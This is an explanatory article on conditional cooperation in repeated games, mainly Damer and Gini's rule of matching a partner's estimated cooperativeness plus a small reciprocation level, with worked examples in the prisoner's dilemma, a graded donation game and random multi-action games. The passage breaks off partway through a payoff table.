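# Reciprocity-based conditional cooperation: matching a partner's cooperativeness and adding a little

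## What does a conditional cooperator have to achieve?

In conditional cooperation, an agent gives something up for a partner's benefit as long as the partner does the same, and it cuts back or stops when the partner does not. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain why self-interested individuals help one another. Computer scientists use it to design software agents that must deal with agents whose intentions they do not know. Starting in 2008, Steven Damer and Maria Gini of the University of Minnesota developed one such design, in which the agent estimates how cooperative its partner is and cooperates slightly more.

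"Partner" means the other player, whatever its intentions; much of the literature writes "opponent" instead. "Cooperation" also has a fairly narrow meaning. In *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, Damer and Gini (2008) reserve the word for cases in which agents sacrifice some of their own payoff for each other and both end up better off than if they had acted only in self-interest. They distinguish this from coordination, where the agents want the same thing and only have to work out how to get it. In their example, each of two agents can give up one dollar so that the other receives two. If both do, each gains a dollar. If only one does, it loses a dollar and the other gains two.

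### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. With the payoffs that most textbooks use, the game looks like this (the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, the second its partner's):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
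|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The agent does better by defecting in both cases, and the partner can reason the same way, so two players who each look after themselves end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would also leave them with less than 3, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

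Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If both players are defecting and one switches to cooperation, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for every player.

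Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950 partly because they doubted that equilibria of this kind were the natural solutions of games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of their report that playing a hundred rounds against the same person is a different game from playing a single round.

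### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, a player can respond to its partner's earlier moves by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, which is impossible in a single-round game.

Repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation. Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. The tenth is an ordinary one-off game, so both defect in it. The ninth then cannot influence the tenth, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It depends heavily on each player being certain that the other is rational and that the other is equally certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 1982 work by David Kreps and colleagues in which a player thinks there is some chance that its partner will return cooperation. That doubt is enough to allow equilibria in which both players defect only near the end. People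 also tend to cooperate in long games of known length until the last few rounds.

The argument has no starting point if nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability *p*, and that the partner cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates expects a total of 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*). An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). The first total is at least as large as the second whenever *p* is at least one half, so with these payoffs an even chance of another round is enough to make cooperation worthwhile against this partner. Nash had already noted, in his comments to Flood and Dresher, that two players who both use this unforgiving strategy are in equilibrium when the game has no fixed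 end.

Constant defection by both players is still an equilibrium, because the best reply to a partner that always defects is to defect. More generally, nearly any sequence of choices can form part of an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, a result known as the folk theorem. In his doctoral dissertation, *Cooperation in Games*, Damer (2019) found the theorem unsatisfying as a guide for building agents, because it does not lead them to a good outcome in particular. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* also criticizes the theorem for showing that players can sustain cooperation but not how they can do it.

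The best-known rule for a conditional cooperator is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy what the partner did in the previous round. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and other conditional cooperators are still usually compared with it.

### A game with degrees of cooperation

Tit-for-tat either cooperates or defects, but in many real dealings a partner can be a little helpful or very helpful. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that cooperating in real-world prisoner's dilemmas usually involves long sequences of actions, and that different sequences amount to different degrees of cooperation.

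A convenient game for thinking about grades is the donation game. In its ordinary form a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, with *b* larger than *c*, and a defector pays and gives nothing. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Autocratic Strategies for Iterated Games with Arbitrary Action Spaces*, analyse a continuous version in which each player picks a level of cooperation from a range. The simplest case is the graded donation game. Each player picks a level between 0 and 1. A player at level *x* pays *c* times *x*, and its partner receives *b* times *x*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an agent at level *x* whose partner is at level *y* earns

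3*y* − *x*

in that round. Full cooperation on both sides pays each player 2, and no cooperation pays each 0. If the agent cooperates fully and the partner not at all, the agent loses 1 and the partner gains 3. These four numbers stand in the same order as those of the prisoner's dilemma, and the temptation is the same: whatever the partner does, an agent that lowers its level by 0.1 saves 0.1. In a single round the only equilibrium is for both to give nothing.

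The two-action game lacks intermediate levels of cooperation. When these are available and both players are at 0.5, each earns 1. If the agent alone moves up to 0.6, it earns 0.9 and its partner earns 1.3. If the partner follows, both earn 1.2. The agent therefore loses little if its partner ignores a small step up, and both players gain if the partner matches it.

As a simplification, costs and benefits in this game rise in straight lines, so more cooperation is always better for the pair. McAvoy and Hauert allow them to follow curves. In one of their examples, the benefit levels off as the donation grows, and two players who always choose the same level do best at about 0.8 on a scale that runs to 2. If both donated 2, each would earn less than half as much. An agent that aimed for the maximum in such a game would donate too much.

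### Three requirements, two of which conflict

Damer and Gini list three properties that a good conditional cooperator should have, and Damer kept the list essentially unchanged in his dissertation eleven years later.

- **Safety against a hostile partner.** The agent's payoff should not fall below the best it could get if the partner's sole aim were to reduce that payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above this floor is 1. In the graded donation game it is 0, since a hostile partner gives nothing and the best answer is to give nothing back.
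- **Cooperation with a willing partner.** When the partner is prepared to cooperate, the two should be able to raise both their payoffs. In the graded donation game they have up to 2 a round each to gain.
- **No continued cooperation with a partner that does not return it.** Damer and Gini tolerate unreturned cooperation over the short term, and give the first move of tit-for-tat as an example. But if the partner has a history of not cooperating, the agent should stop.

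The last property guards against exploitation, in which a player gains from another's cooperation but returns less than it receives. Damer and Gini required their test games to allow exploitation, because methods developed where it is impossible might have no defence against it elsewhere.

An agent can easily meet some of these requirements by giving up on the others. An unconditional defector never cooperates, so nobody can exploit it, but it will never earn more than 0 with another unconditional defector or with a partner that copies it. An agent that always cooperates fully does very well with a willing partner but loses 1 in every round against an unconditional defector.

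A natural compromise is to observe the partner's level of cooperation and match it. A matching agent gives nothing to a partner that gives nothing, and gives fully to a partner that gives fully. But if two matching agents both begin at 0, each observes 0 and stays there, even though either would have matched any offer and together they could have had 2 a round each. Damer writes that two agents that only respond to cooperation they already see "will each wait for the other to make the first move."

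An agent that gives nothing cannot tell a matching partner from an unconditional defector, even after a thousand rounds, because both give nothing in return. It can find out only by offering something and seeing whether the partner's level changes, and it has to make that offer without evidence that the partner will reciprocate. This is why the second and third requirements conflict. Cooperating with willing partners requires someone to cooperate before there is any sign of a return, while protection from exploitation requires holding back until there is one.

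An agent must therefore risk some unreturned cooperation to find out whether its partner will reciprocate, but it can choose how much to offer and for how long. Tit-for-tat makes a single full offer at the start. Against an unconditional defector in the donation game, it loses 1 and then gives nothing more. Because it doesn't repeat the offer, two tit-for-tat players who have both come to defect will go on defecting. The alternative is to keep making a much smaller offer. An agent that gives 0.1 to an unresponsive partner loses 0.1 a round, and one round of full mutual cooperation would make up for twenty such rounds.

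Damer and Gini chose the small standing offer. Under their reciprocation rule, an agent estimates how cooperative its partner is and sets its own cooperativeness to that estimate plus a small fixed amount, keeping the result between 0 and 1. They call the fixed amount the reciprocation level, *R*, and usually set it to 0.1. When two agents follow the rule, each tries to be slightly more cooperative than the other, so both become more cooperative.

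*Achieving Cooperation in a Minimally Constrained Environment* (Damer and Gini, 2008), a conference paper, introduced the approach, and the technical report with the three requirements came out the same year. Two later papers, *Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2010) and *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents* (Damer and Gini), write the rule as *A* = *B* + *R*. *A* is the agent's attitude, a measure of cooperativeness defined as the weight it puts on its partner's payoff. *B* is the agent's belief about its partner's attitude, and *R* is the reciprocation level it adds. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used the same rule for agents that learn to play simple video games by deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks through trial and error. Their agent uses one network to estimate how cooperative its partner is and then adds a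 reciprocation level.

The rule does not strictly meet all three requirements. Against an unconditional defector in the graded donation game, an agent that correctly estimates its partner's level as 0 still gives 0.1 in every round, so it earns −0.1 per round when it could have earned 0. Tit-for-tat loses 1 only once, so its average loss per round approaches 0 as the game gets longer. Damer and Gini recognised this weakness from the start. They concede in their technical report that an agent facing a hostile partner "will never reach the conclusion that cooperation is impossible", and they accepted a small permanent loss so that the agent would never stop offering to cooperate.

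## How does the reciprocation rule work, and why is a small addition enough?

Before each game, an agent that follows the rule adds the reciprocation level *R* to its belief *B* about its partner's attitude, and adopts the sum as its own attitude:

*A* = *B* + *R*

If the sum falls below 0, the agent uses 0, and if it rises above 1, the agent uses 1. With *R* = 0.1, a belief of 0.3 leads to an attitude of 0.4, a belief of 0.95 leads to 1, and a belief of −0.5 leads to 0. The algorithm in Damer and Gini's 2008 technical report adds 0.1 without stating these limits, but their 2010 paper includes them.

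### Why the attitude stays between 0 and 1

Attitudes can in principle go down to −1, and a negative attitude makes an agent treat its partner's losses as gains. At −0.5, it would give up as much as 50 cents to make its partner lose a dollar. Damer and Gini rule out negative attitudes because revenge lowers the avenger's own payoff. Damer tested combinations of attitudes on a thousand randomly generated games. An agent with a hostile partner did badly whatever its own attitude, but it generally did best with an attitude close to 0. This advantage grew as the partner became more hostile.

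This argument is only about the immediate loss from taking revenge. The threat of punishment might make a partner behave better. Elsewhere in his dissertation, Damer studies strategies that punish a partner for turning down an acceptable outcome. An agent that follows the reciprocation rule can only withdraw its cooperation.

The upper limit of 1 prevents excessive generosity. Two agents with attitudes of 1 both want the largest possible total, so they have nothing to disagree about. Above 1, each cares more about the other's payoff than about its own, and they conflict again. Suppose two agents can split three dollars into two and one, but get nothing unless they agree on who takes the two. With an attitude of 1.5, an agent values the smaller share at 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 and the larger share at 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5. Both hold out for the smaller share, and if neither gives in, both get nothing.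 Damer and Gini describe play above 1 as a possible contest to make the other side accept a higher payoff. Without the limit, two agents that follow the rule would end up in this contest, since each would keep setting its attitude 0.1 above the other's.

### Two agents that follow the rule

The calculations below use the graded donation game to show what happens over time. They are a simplified illustration and do not come from Damer and Gini. In this version, a player's cooperativeness is the level it picks, so *A* is the agent's own level and *B* is its estimate of its partner's. Each player also sees exactly which level the other picked in the previous round. As before, a player at level *x* whose partner is at level *y* earns 3*y* − *x*.

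Take two agents with *R* = 0.1 that both start with a belief of 0. Each plays 0.1 in the first round. Each then sees 0.1 and plays 0.2, and so on:

| Round | Each agent's belief | Level each plays | Payoff to each | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
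| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 13.0 |

The agents reach full cooperation in round 10. In round 11 the rule would raise each agent's level to 1.1, but the upper limit is 1, so both stay there.

Neither agent offers more than 0.1 above what it last received. The offers still grow, because each agent adds to a level that includes its partner's addition. Starting from a belief of 0, both agents play *t* times *R* in round *t* until they reach 1, which takes about 1/*R* rounds. Under these assumptions, any positive addition eventually leads to full cooperation, so a small one is enough. Its size only determines how long the agents take. Damer and Gini, and later Wang and colleagues, keep the addition small both for this reason and to limit the loss to a partner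 that does not cooperate.

Because of the slow start, each agent earns 11 over the first ten rounds, compared with 20 if both had cooperated fully from the beginning. With *R* = 0.05, the climb takes twenty rounds and the shortfall grows from 9 to 19. Real agents take longer than in this illustration because they have to infer their partner's attitude from its actions. In the 2010 experiments by Damer and Gini, two agents with *R* = 0.1 needed about 30 games.

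With *R* = 0, the same two agents only match each other, so they stay deadlocked at 0. If they start at different levels, they swap levels each round. An agent at 0.2 and a partner at 0.6 play 0.6 and 0.2 in the next round, then 0.2 and 0.6 again, and their average stays at 0.4.

### Other kinds of partner

The permanent gift of 0.1 to an unconditional defector depends partly on the scale. Levels in the graded donation game can't go below 0, so the lowest possible belief is 0 and the lowest possible offer is *R*. Attitudes can be negative, however, and an agent that correctly estimates its partner's attitude at −0.1 or lower adopts an attitude of exactly 0. On that scale, the agent extends the permanent gift to partners that are indifferent or only slightly hostile.

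A partner might also pick some level *a* and keep to it whatever the agent does. The agent then plays *a* + *R* from the second round on, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. If the partner stays at 0.4, the agent plays 0.5 and earns 0.7 a round. It would earn 0.8 by matching exactly, so the addition again lowers its payoff by 0.1 a round without raising the partner's cooperation.

An agent that follows the rule lowers its cooperation much faster than it raises it. If a fully cooperative partner stops cooperating, the agent gives 1 for one more round and then 0.1 for as long as the partner gives nothing. If the partner later starts to reciprocate again, it has the agent's 0.1 to respond to, and cooperation can build up again.

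One player that adds a little is enough to break the deadlock, even if its partner only matches it exactly. If the agent adds 0.1, it plays 0.1 in the first round while the partner plays 0. In the second round the partner rises to 0.1, but the agent stays at 0.1 because it has only seen the partner's 0. The agent moves to 0.2 in the third round, and the partner follows in the fourth. The agent reaches 1 in round 19 and the partner in round 20, which is about twice as long as it takes when both players add 0.1.

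### The sum of the two additions

All of these partners that respond to the agent fit one formula. Let the agent add *R* to the level it sees, and let its partner add *S*. For a partner that gives slightly less than it receives, *S* is negative. The agent's next level is its partner's current level plus *R*. That current level is in turn the agent's previous level plus *S*. So, as long as neither player hits a limit, the agent's level changes over two rounds by

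*R* + *S*

and the partner's level changes by the same amount. Cooperation rises if the sum is positive and falls if it is negative. When the sum is exactly 0, the two players go on repeating the levels they started with.

Some partners always give *d* less than the agent gave in the previous round, but never less than 0. With such a partner, *S* is −*d*, and both players' levels change by an average of (*R* − *d*)/2 a round. If *d* is smaller than *R*, the agent's level rises to 1 and its partner's to 1 − *d*. With *R* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.05, the average rise is only 0.025 a round, and the two players need 38 rounds to reach 1 and 0.95.

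If *d* is larger than *R*, cooperation collapses. Suppose *d* is 0.15 and both players start at full cooperation. The partner drops to 0.85 in round 2, the agent drops to 0.95 in round 3, and each keeps lowering its cooperation in response to the other. By round 37 the partner is at 0 and the agent is at 0.1, the same level the agent would reach with an unconditional defector. The two partners differ by only 0.1 in how far they undercut the agent, yet one pair ends up at nearly full cooperation and the other at almost none.

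The table shows where an agent with *R* = 0.1 ends up in each case.

| Partner | Agent's final level | Partner's final level | Agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.1, like the agent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matches exactly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gives 0.05 less than it received | 1 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Gives 0.15 less than it received | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Always plays 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Never cooperates | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

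### When the estimate is wrong

An agent that consistently underestimates its partner affects the climb in the same way as one that deliberately gives less. If it reads every level 0.15 too low and then adds 0.1, it responds with 0.05 less than it received. When both agents make this error, their true additions sum to −0.1 and they can't climb. Starting from full cooperation, they would slide down to 0.1 and stay there, each estimating the other at 0. If only one of them makes the error, the sum is still +0.05, so cooperation rises at a quarter of the usual speed. Two agents with the same *R* keep climbing only if their average underestimate is smaller than *R*.

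The addition also reduces the harm from occasional errors. Suppose that two fully cooperative agents are both at 1 and one misreads the other's level as 0.7. With *R* = 0, it plays 0.7. Its partner copies the 0.7 in the next round, the agent copies it back in the round after that, and they continue this way forever. With *R* = 0.1, the agent responds to the misreading with 0.8, its partner answers with 0.9, and the agent answers that with 1, so both are fully cooperative again.

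Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, also found that unintended errors reduced cooperation when a partner strictly followed tit-for-tat. Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled players that choose a degree of cooperation and sometimes make mistakes. They looked for cooperative strategies that prevent defectors from spreading through a population that uses them. The successful strategies always offer more than the partner did in the previous round, as the reciprocation rule does below its upper limit. But they also open with a high offer, and they cooperate fully only with a partner that cooperates fully. By contrast, a reciprocating agent with *R* = 0.1 and an initial belief of 0 opens with a low offer, and it cooperates fully with a partner that has only reached 0.9.

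Generosity does not guarantee that cooperation survives in a population. In the model in *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, which allows a limited set of strategies, a generous strategy earns the maximum possible payoff against its own type, but uncooperative strategies can always invade. The reciprocation rule's success with a copy of itself is therefore weak evidence about how it would do among many different strategies.

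Errors may also explain a result that seems to contradict the illustration. Damer and Gini tried seven reciprocation levels between −0.5 and 0.5 and found that every non-negative level produced cooperation, including 0. Two agents with *R* = 0 would stay at 0 if they started there and saw each other's levels exactly, but in the experiments they had to estimate attitudes. The lower limit raises negative attitudes to 0, so overestimates and underestimates may not cancel out. Suppose the partner's true attitude is 0 and the agent is equally likely to estimate it at 0.1 or −0.1. The agent's own attitude is then either 0.1 or 0, which averages 0.05 even though the agent added nothing on purpose.

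This would be enough to lift two agents' attitudes from the bottom of the range. Their attitudes would then drift up and down with the errors, and the upper limit would tend to push them down again near 1. The agents might not reach full cooperation, but in these games attitudes of 0.2 or 0.3 on both sides already bring most of the gain. This explanation is likely, but it would make cooperation at *R* = 0 depend on errors that happen to help. A positive addition gives the agents a steady push upward even when their estimates are good.

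An agent can reduce the effect of errors by changing its estimate gradually. A single reading of the partner's behaviour can be misleading, either because the detector makes a mistake or because the partner's behaviour varies by chance. Wang and colleagues' agent therefore keeps a share 1 − *α* of its old estimate and takes the remaining share *α* from the latest reading, before adding the reciprocation level. If both agents do this, their climb slows from *R* per step to *α* times *R*. Wang and colleagues set *α* to 1, which means no smoothing, in one of their two games and to 0.02 in the other. With the lower value, an addition of 0.1 would raise cooperation by only 0.002 per step, so going from 0.1 to 1 would take 450 steps, but one bad reading would move the estimate only a fiftieth as far. Smoothing does not remove a consistent underestimate, which would still block the climb if it were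 larger than *R*.

A small addition can also fail because the partner cannot see it. In the graded donation game, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is visible at once, but the ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only two actions. Damer and Gini calculate that an agent in that game cooperates only if its attitude is above about 0.66. An agent at 0.5 still defects, so its partner cannot tell it from a hostile agent. If two agents each raised their attitude from 0 to 0.1, both would still see only defection and have no reason to go to 0.2.

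## How can an agent cooperate when no action is labelled cooperative?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player knows from the start which action helps its partner. Damer and Gini wanted an agent that could cooperate without this knowledge. They had two agents play each other for many rounds, with a newly generated game in each round.

### A new game every round

Each agent has 16 actions, and both choose at the same time, so a game has 16 × 16 = 256 possible outcomes. For every outcome, a computer draws one payoff for each agent from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Both agents see all the payoffs before they choose. Each agent then assigns a probability to each of its actions, the computer draws an action from those probabilities, and each agent learns what the other played. A full run lasts 1,000 games.

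No action in such a game is cooperative in itself. In one random game that Damer and Gini print in full, the first player's fifteenth action gives the second player a payoff between 0.02 and 0.99, depending on what the second player does.

An agent cannot use tit-for-tat here because it does not know which actions count as cooperation. Copying the partner's last action is pointless because the seventh action in one game has no connection with the seventh action in the next. In fictitious play, an agent counts how often its partner has chosen each action in a game and plays the best reply to those frequencies, which fails here because the agent never sees the same game twice. Damer and Gini also rule out methods for stochastic games, in which players move among a limited number of recurring situations.

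Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, ran a simulated tournament between tit-for-tat and six other agents, using simpler games with two actions and changing payoffs. When every game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat took over the simulated population. When the tournament included all kinds of symmetric games, tit-for-tat quickly lost ground, even though the payoffs always made it better for both players to choose the first action than for both to choose the second. In asymmetric games, it did no better than an agent that chose at random.

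Damer rejects the alternative of concluding that a partner is cooperating whenever the agent's payoff is higher than expected, because the partner chose without knowing what the agent would do. A high or low payoff may therefore be an accident.

### The modified game

Damer and Gini's solution is to work out which actions a player with a given attitude would choose. An agent with attitude *A*, whose partner has attitude *B*, proceeds as follows:

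1. It replaces its own payoff in each of the 256 outcomes with its own payoff plus *A* times its partner's.
2. It replaces its partner's payoff with the partner's payoff plus *B* times its own.
3. It finds a Nash equilibrium of this modified game, which gives a probability for each action of each player.
4. It plays its own part of that equilibrium in the original game and receives the original payoff.

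The attitude therefore affects only how the agent chooses. A self-interested agent can adopt a positive attitude to get cooperation in return.

The idea comes from attempts to explain human behaviour, for which economists such as David Levine have used similar weights. As Damer and Gini recount, Valavanis proposed modifying games to reflect each player's preferences about the other's utility. Frohlich then pointed out that this can be circular, because if each player's satisfaction depends on the other's, neither may have a definite value. The modified game avoids the problem because each player puts weight on the other's original payoff, which is a fixed number. Psychologists who study social value orientation, a person's general concern for other people's outcomes, express an equivalent weight as an angle, with 45 degrees corresponding to an attitude of 1.

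*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to games that never repeat and have no labelled actions. The agent also adds its partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight, to its own, but the weight is the probability it assigns to the partner being the same type of agent. The weight starts at 0.5, so the agent is fairly generous to strangers, and falls towards 0 if the partner behaves selfishly. Damer and Gini's agent starts out much less generous but never withdraws its small addition.

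### A small example

The following game is an illustration with two actions per player. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff.

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Top** | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.73 |
| **Agent plays Bottom** | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.10 |

If both players are indifferent, the modified game is the same as the original. The agent does better with Bottom whatever its partner does, and the partner does better with Left whatever the agent does. Playing Bottom and Left gives them 0.50 and 0.40, although Top and Right would have given them 0.80 and 0.73.

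Now let both have an attitude of 0.1. For Top and Right, the agent's modified payoff is 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.873, and its partner's is 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.810. The other cells work the same way:

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Top** | 0.555, 0.798 | 0.873, 0.810 |
| **Agent plays Bottom** | 0.540, 0.450 | 0.850, 0.184 |

The agent now prefers Top in both columns. The partner can work this out, and its best reply to Top is Right, since 0.810 is more than 0.798. (Top, Right) is therefore the only equilibrium. The players choose these actions in the original game and earn 0.80 and 0.73.

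Small attitudes are enough here because each player can help the other while giving up little. When the partner plays Right, the agent loses 0.04 by choosing Top, and its partner gains 0.63. In general, an agent accepts a loss to help its partner if its attitude is greater than the loss divided by the partner's gain. Here that ratio is about 0.06.

If the agent has an attitude of 0.1 and its partner is indifferent, the agent plays Top and the partner plays Left. The agent gets 0.48 instead of the 0.50 it would get if it were also indifferent, while its partner's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.75.

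### How much attitudes are worth on average

When Damer and Gini compared attitudes over 1,000 random games, both players knew each other's attitude and used the same equilibrium.

Damer and Gini report that two indifferent agents average about 0.80 each, far more than the 0.5 they would get from an outcome picked at random. The average rises to 0.87 when both agents have attitudes of 0.2 and to 0.90 when both have attitudes of 1, so the first 0.2 brings about 70 percent of the total gain. Payoffs level off once both attitudes reach 0.2 or 0.3. This suits an agent that adds 0.1 at a time, because two or three additions on each side bring most of the benefit.

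An agent's payoff depends mostly on its partner's attitude and less on its own. Damer found that an agent with a partner whose attitude is positive gets a higher payoff with an attitude of 0.1 than with 0, even though any attitude other than 0 makes the agent pass up some payoff. Its payoff falls slightly as its attitude rises above 0.1.

Suppose the partner in the example game has an attitude of 0.1. If it knows that the agent is indifferent, it expects the agent to play Bottom. Right would then give the partner only 0.10, so it plays Left and the agent earns 0.50. If the agent's attitude is also 0.1, the partner can safely play Right, and the agent earns 0.80. Right is safe because an agent with a slightly positive attitude won't take a small extra gain that greatly reduces the partner's payoff.

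The advantage depends on the partner needing this assurance. In the example, a partner with an attitude above about 0.88 would play Right even against an indifferent agent, which would then earn 0.84 by playing Bottom. Similarly, when Damer allowed attitudes above 1, an agent with an attitude of 0.1 no longer earned more against such generous partners than an agent with an attitude of 0.

Damer and Gini found that a slightly positive attitude helped even when the partner was indifferent. So the standing offer of 0.1 need not leave the agent worse off on average in these games, provided the partner knows about it. The agent can still lose by it in a single game, as in the drop from 0.50 to 0.48.

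### Fewer actions and other payoffs

The plateau depends on how many actions each player has. With only two, Damer found no plateau, and an agent did best with an attitude close to 0. Results varied widely from game to game. In some of these games, each player has one action that is best whatever the attitudes, so attitudes make no difference. The plateau appears as the number of actions grows and gets higher beyond 16. Damer and Gini settled on 16 because finding equilibria in larger games takes much more computing time.

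A rough calculation suggests why more actions help. Suppose an agent knows what its partner will do and compares its possible replies, with payoffs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With 16 replies, the agent's best and second-best payoffs differ by about 0.06 on average. The partner's payoffs under two random replies differ by about 0.33 on average, and half the time the agent's second choice is better for the partner. The typical ratio of the agent's loss to the partner's gain is then about 0.18, close to where the plateau begins. With two replies, the agent's average loss is 0.33 and the ratio is about 1, so an attitude of 0.1 or 0.2 would rarely change its choice.

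The distribution of payoffs matters too. When Damer and Gini drew payoffs from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the results for 16 actions looked like those for four actions with uniformly distributed payoffs. Both players still gained from positive attitudes, but there was no plateau, even in games with 128 actions.

Damer attributes this to the lack of an upper limit on Gaussian payoffs. Uniform payoffs cannot exceed 1, so once both players are getting about 0.9, neither can gain much more. A Gaussian game may contain a few outcomes that are extremely good for one player. If one player is more generous, the two can settle on an outcome that favours the other, which gives each a reason to lower its attitude. The uniform games therefore favour the method, and the figures of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.90 should not be expected to carry over to other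 games.

When players had unequal numbers of actions, an agent usually did worse with fewer actions. But a hostile agent with a well-meaning partner did better, because it had fewer ways to sacrifice its own payoff to hurt the partner.

### Wrong beliefs and false announcements

An agent needs its partner's attitude to construct the modified game, and it has to rely on its belief about that attitude. The partner also has a belief about the agent's attitude, and an error in either belief can keep two willing players from cooperating. In the example game, suppose both have an attitude of 0.1 but each believes the other is indifferent. The agent plays Top. Its partner expects Bottom and plays Left to protect itself, so the agent gets 0.48 when it could have had 0.80.

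Damer and Gini tested two simple assumptions an agent might make about its partner. When each agent assumed the other was indifferent, they could not cooperate, because neither benefited from an improvement in the other's attitude. When each assumed the other shared its own attitude, they did better, though they earned slightly less than if both had held the lower of the two attitudes. In a third test, each agent knew the other's attitude with a random error. Small errors left most of the gains intact, so an agent can manage with a rough estimate, but larger errors made the plateau lower and narrower.

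Agents cannot rely on each other to announce their attitudes honestly, because an indifferent agent has a reason to lie. In the example, suppose the partner has an attitude of 0.1 and the agent is indifferent. If the agent tells the truth, it earns 0.50 and its partner earns 0.40. If it claims an attitude of 1 and its partner believes it, the partner plays Right, the agent plays Bottom, and the agent earns 0.84 while its partner earns 0.10.

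Damer found that across the random games, claiming an attitude of 1 was most profitable for an indifferent agent, and that believing a false claim nearly always hurt the partner. One exception is that a hostile player can gain from believing an indifferent player's false claim to be hostile, because the belief keeps it from sacrificing its own payoff to do harm. In *Identifying and Responding to Cooperative Actions in General-sum Normal Form Games*, Damer concludes that agents cannot coordinate their attitudes by communicating and must learn them from each other's actions.

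This objection applies when the partner simply believes the announcement. An agent could instead treat an announcement as weak evidence and check it against later behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest something similar for outward signs of cooperativeness, which would affect only their agent's starting belief. A few defections would then expose a false signaller. An announcement might therefore speed up learning, but it could not replace it.

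### Several equilibria

Even two agents that know each other's attitudes exactly can fail, because a game may have more than one Nash equilibrium. Damer and Gini say their random games usually have about eight, and they list six for the game they print in full. In one of the six, each player uses a single action, and they earn 0.93 and 0.99. In the other five, both players randomise over four or five actions.

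An equilibrium action is a good choice only if the partner plays its part of the same equilibrium. Damer writes that if the agents aim for different equilibria, their payoffs are effectively random, and they do significantly worse than if they had used the same equilibrium without trying to cooperate. When Damer and Gini had each agent pick an equilibrium at random, cooperation became impossible, and agents with lower attitudes earned more.

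Game theorists have proposed many ways to select one equilibrium but have not agreed on any. Damer and Gini use the Lemke-Howson algorithm, a standard procedure for finding equilibria, which can return different ones depending on a starting parameter. Two agents with the same parameter and correct beliefs will find the same equilibrium. An agent that doesn't know its partner's parameter has to learn it along with the partner's attitude. An agent may have reason to hide its attitude but not this parameter, since equilibrium play already assumes that the partner knows the probabilities behind each choice.

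Agreeing on an equilibrium doesn't ensure that it is a good one. In a game with 256 outcomes and uniformly distributed payoffs, the outcome with the highest total would give the players about 0.96 each on average, but Damer and Gini's agents with attitudes of 1 got 0.90. This is probably because an outcome is an equilibrium for these agents whenever neither can raise the total by changing only its own action, even if another outcome has a higher total.

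In the main experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, only one player decides at a time, so the agent doesn't have to anticipate a simultaneous choice. Qi and Vul kept simultaneous choices, but their more sophisticated agents predict the partner's action from a simple model of how it decides, then respond to the prediction. Damer and Gini's agent could do the same with its estimates, but it instead chooses its action to signal a cooperative attitude. Damer concedes that forming a prediction of the partner's behaviour and then discarding it seems wasteful, but the approach works in these games.

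### Why small additions do not show in the prisoner's dilemma

The method also applies to games with labelled actions, where it can work much less well. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with attitude *A* has these modified payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
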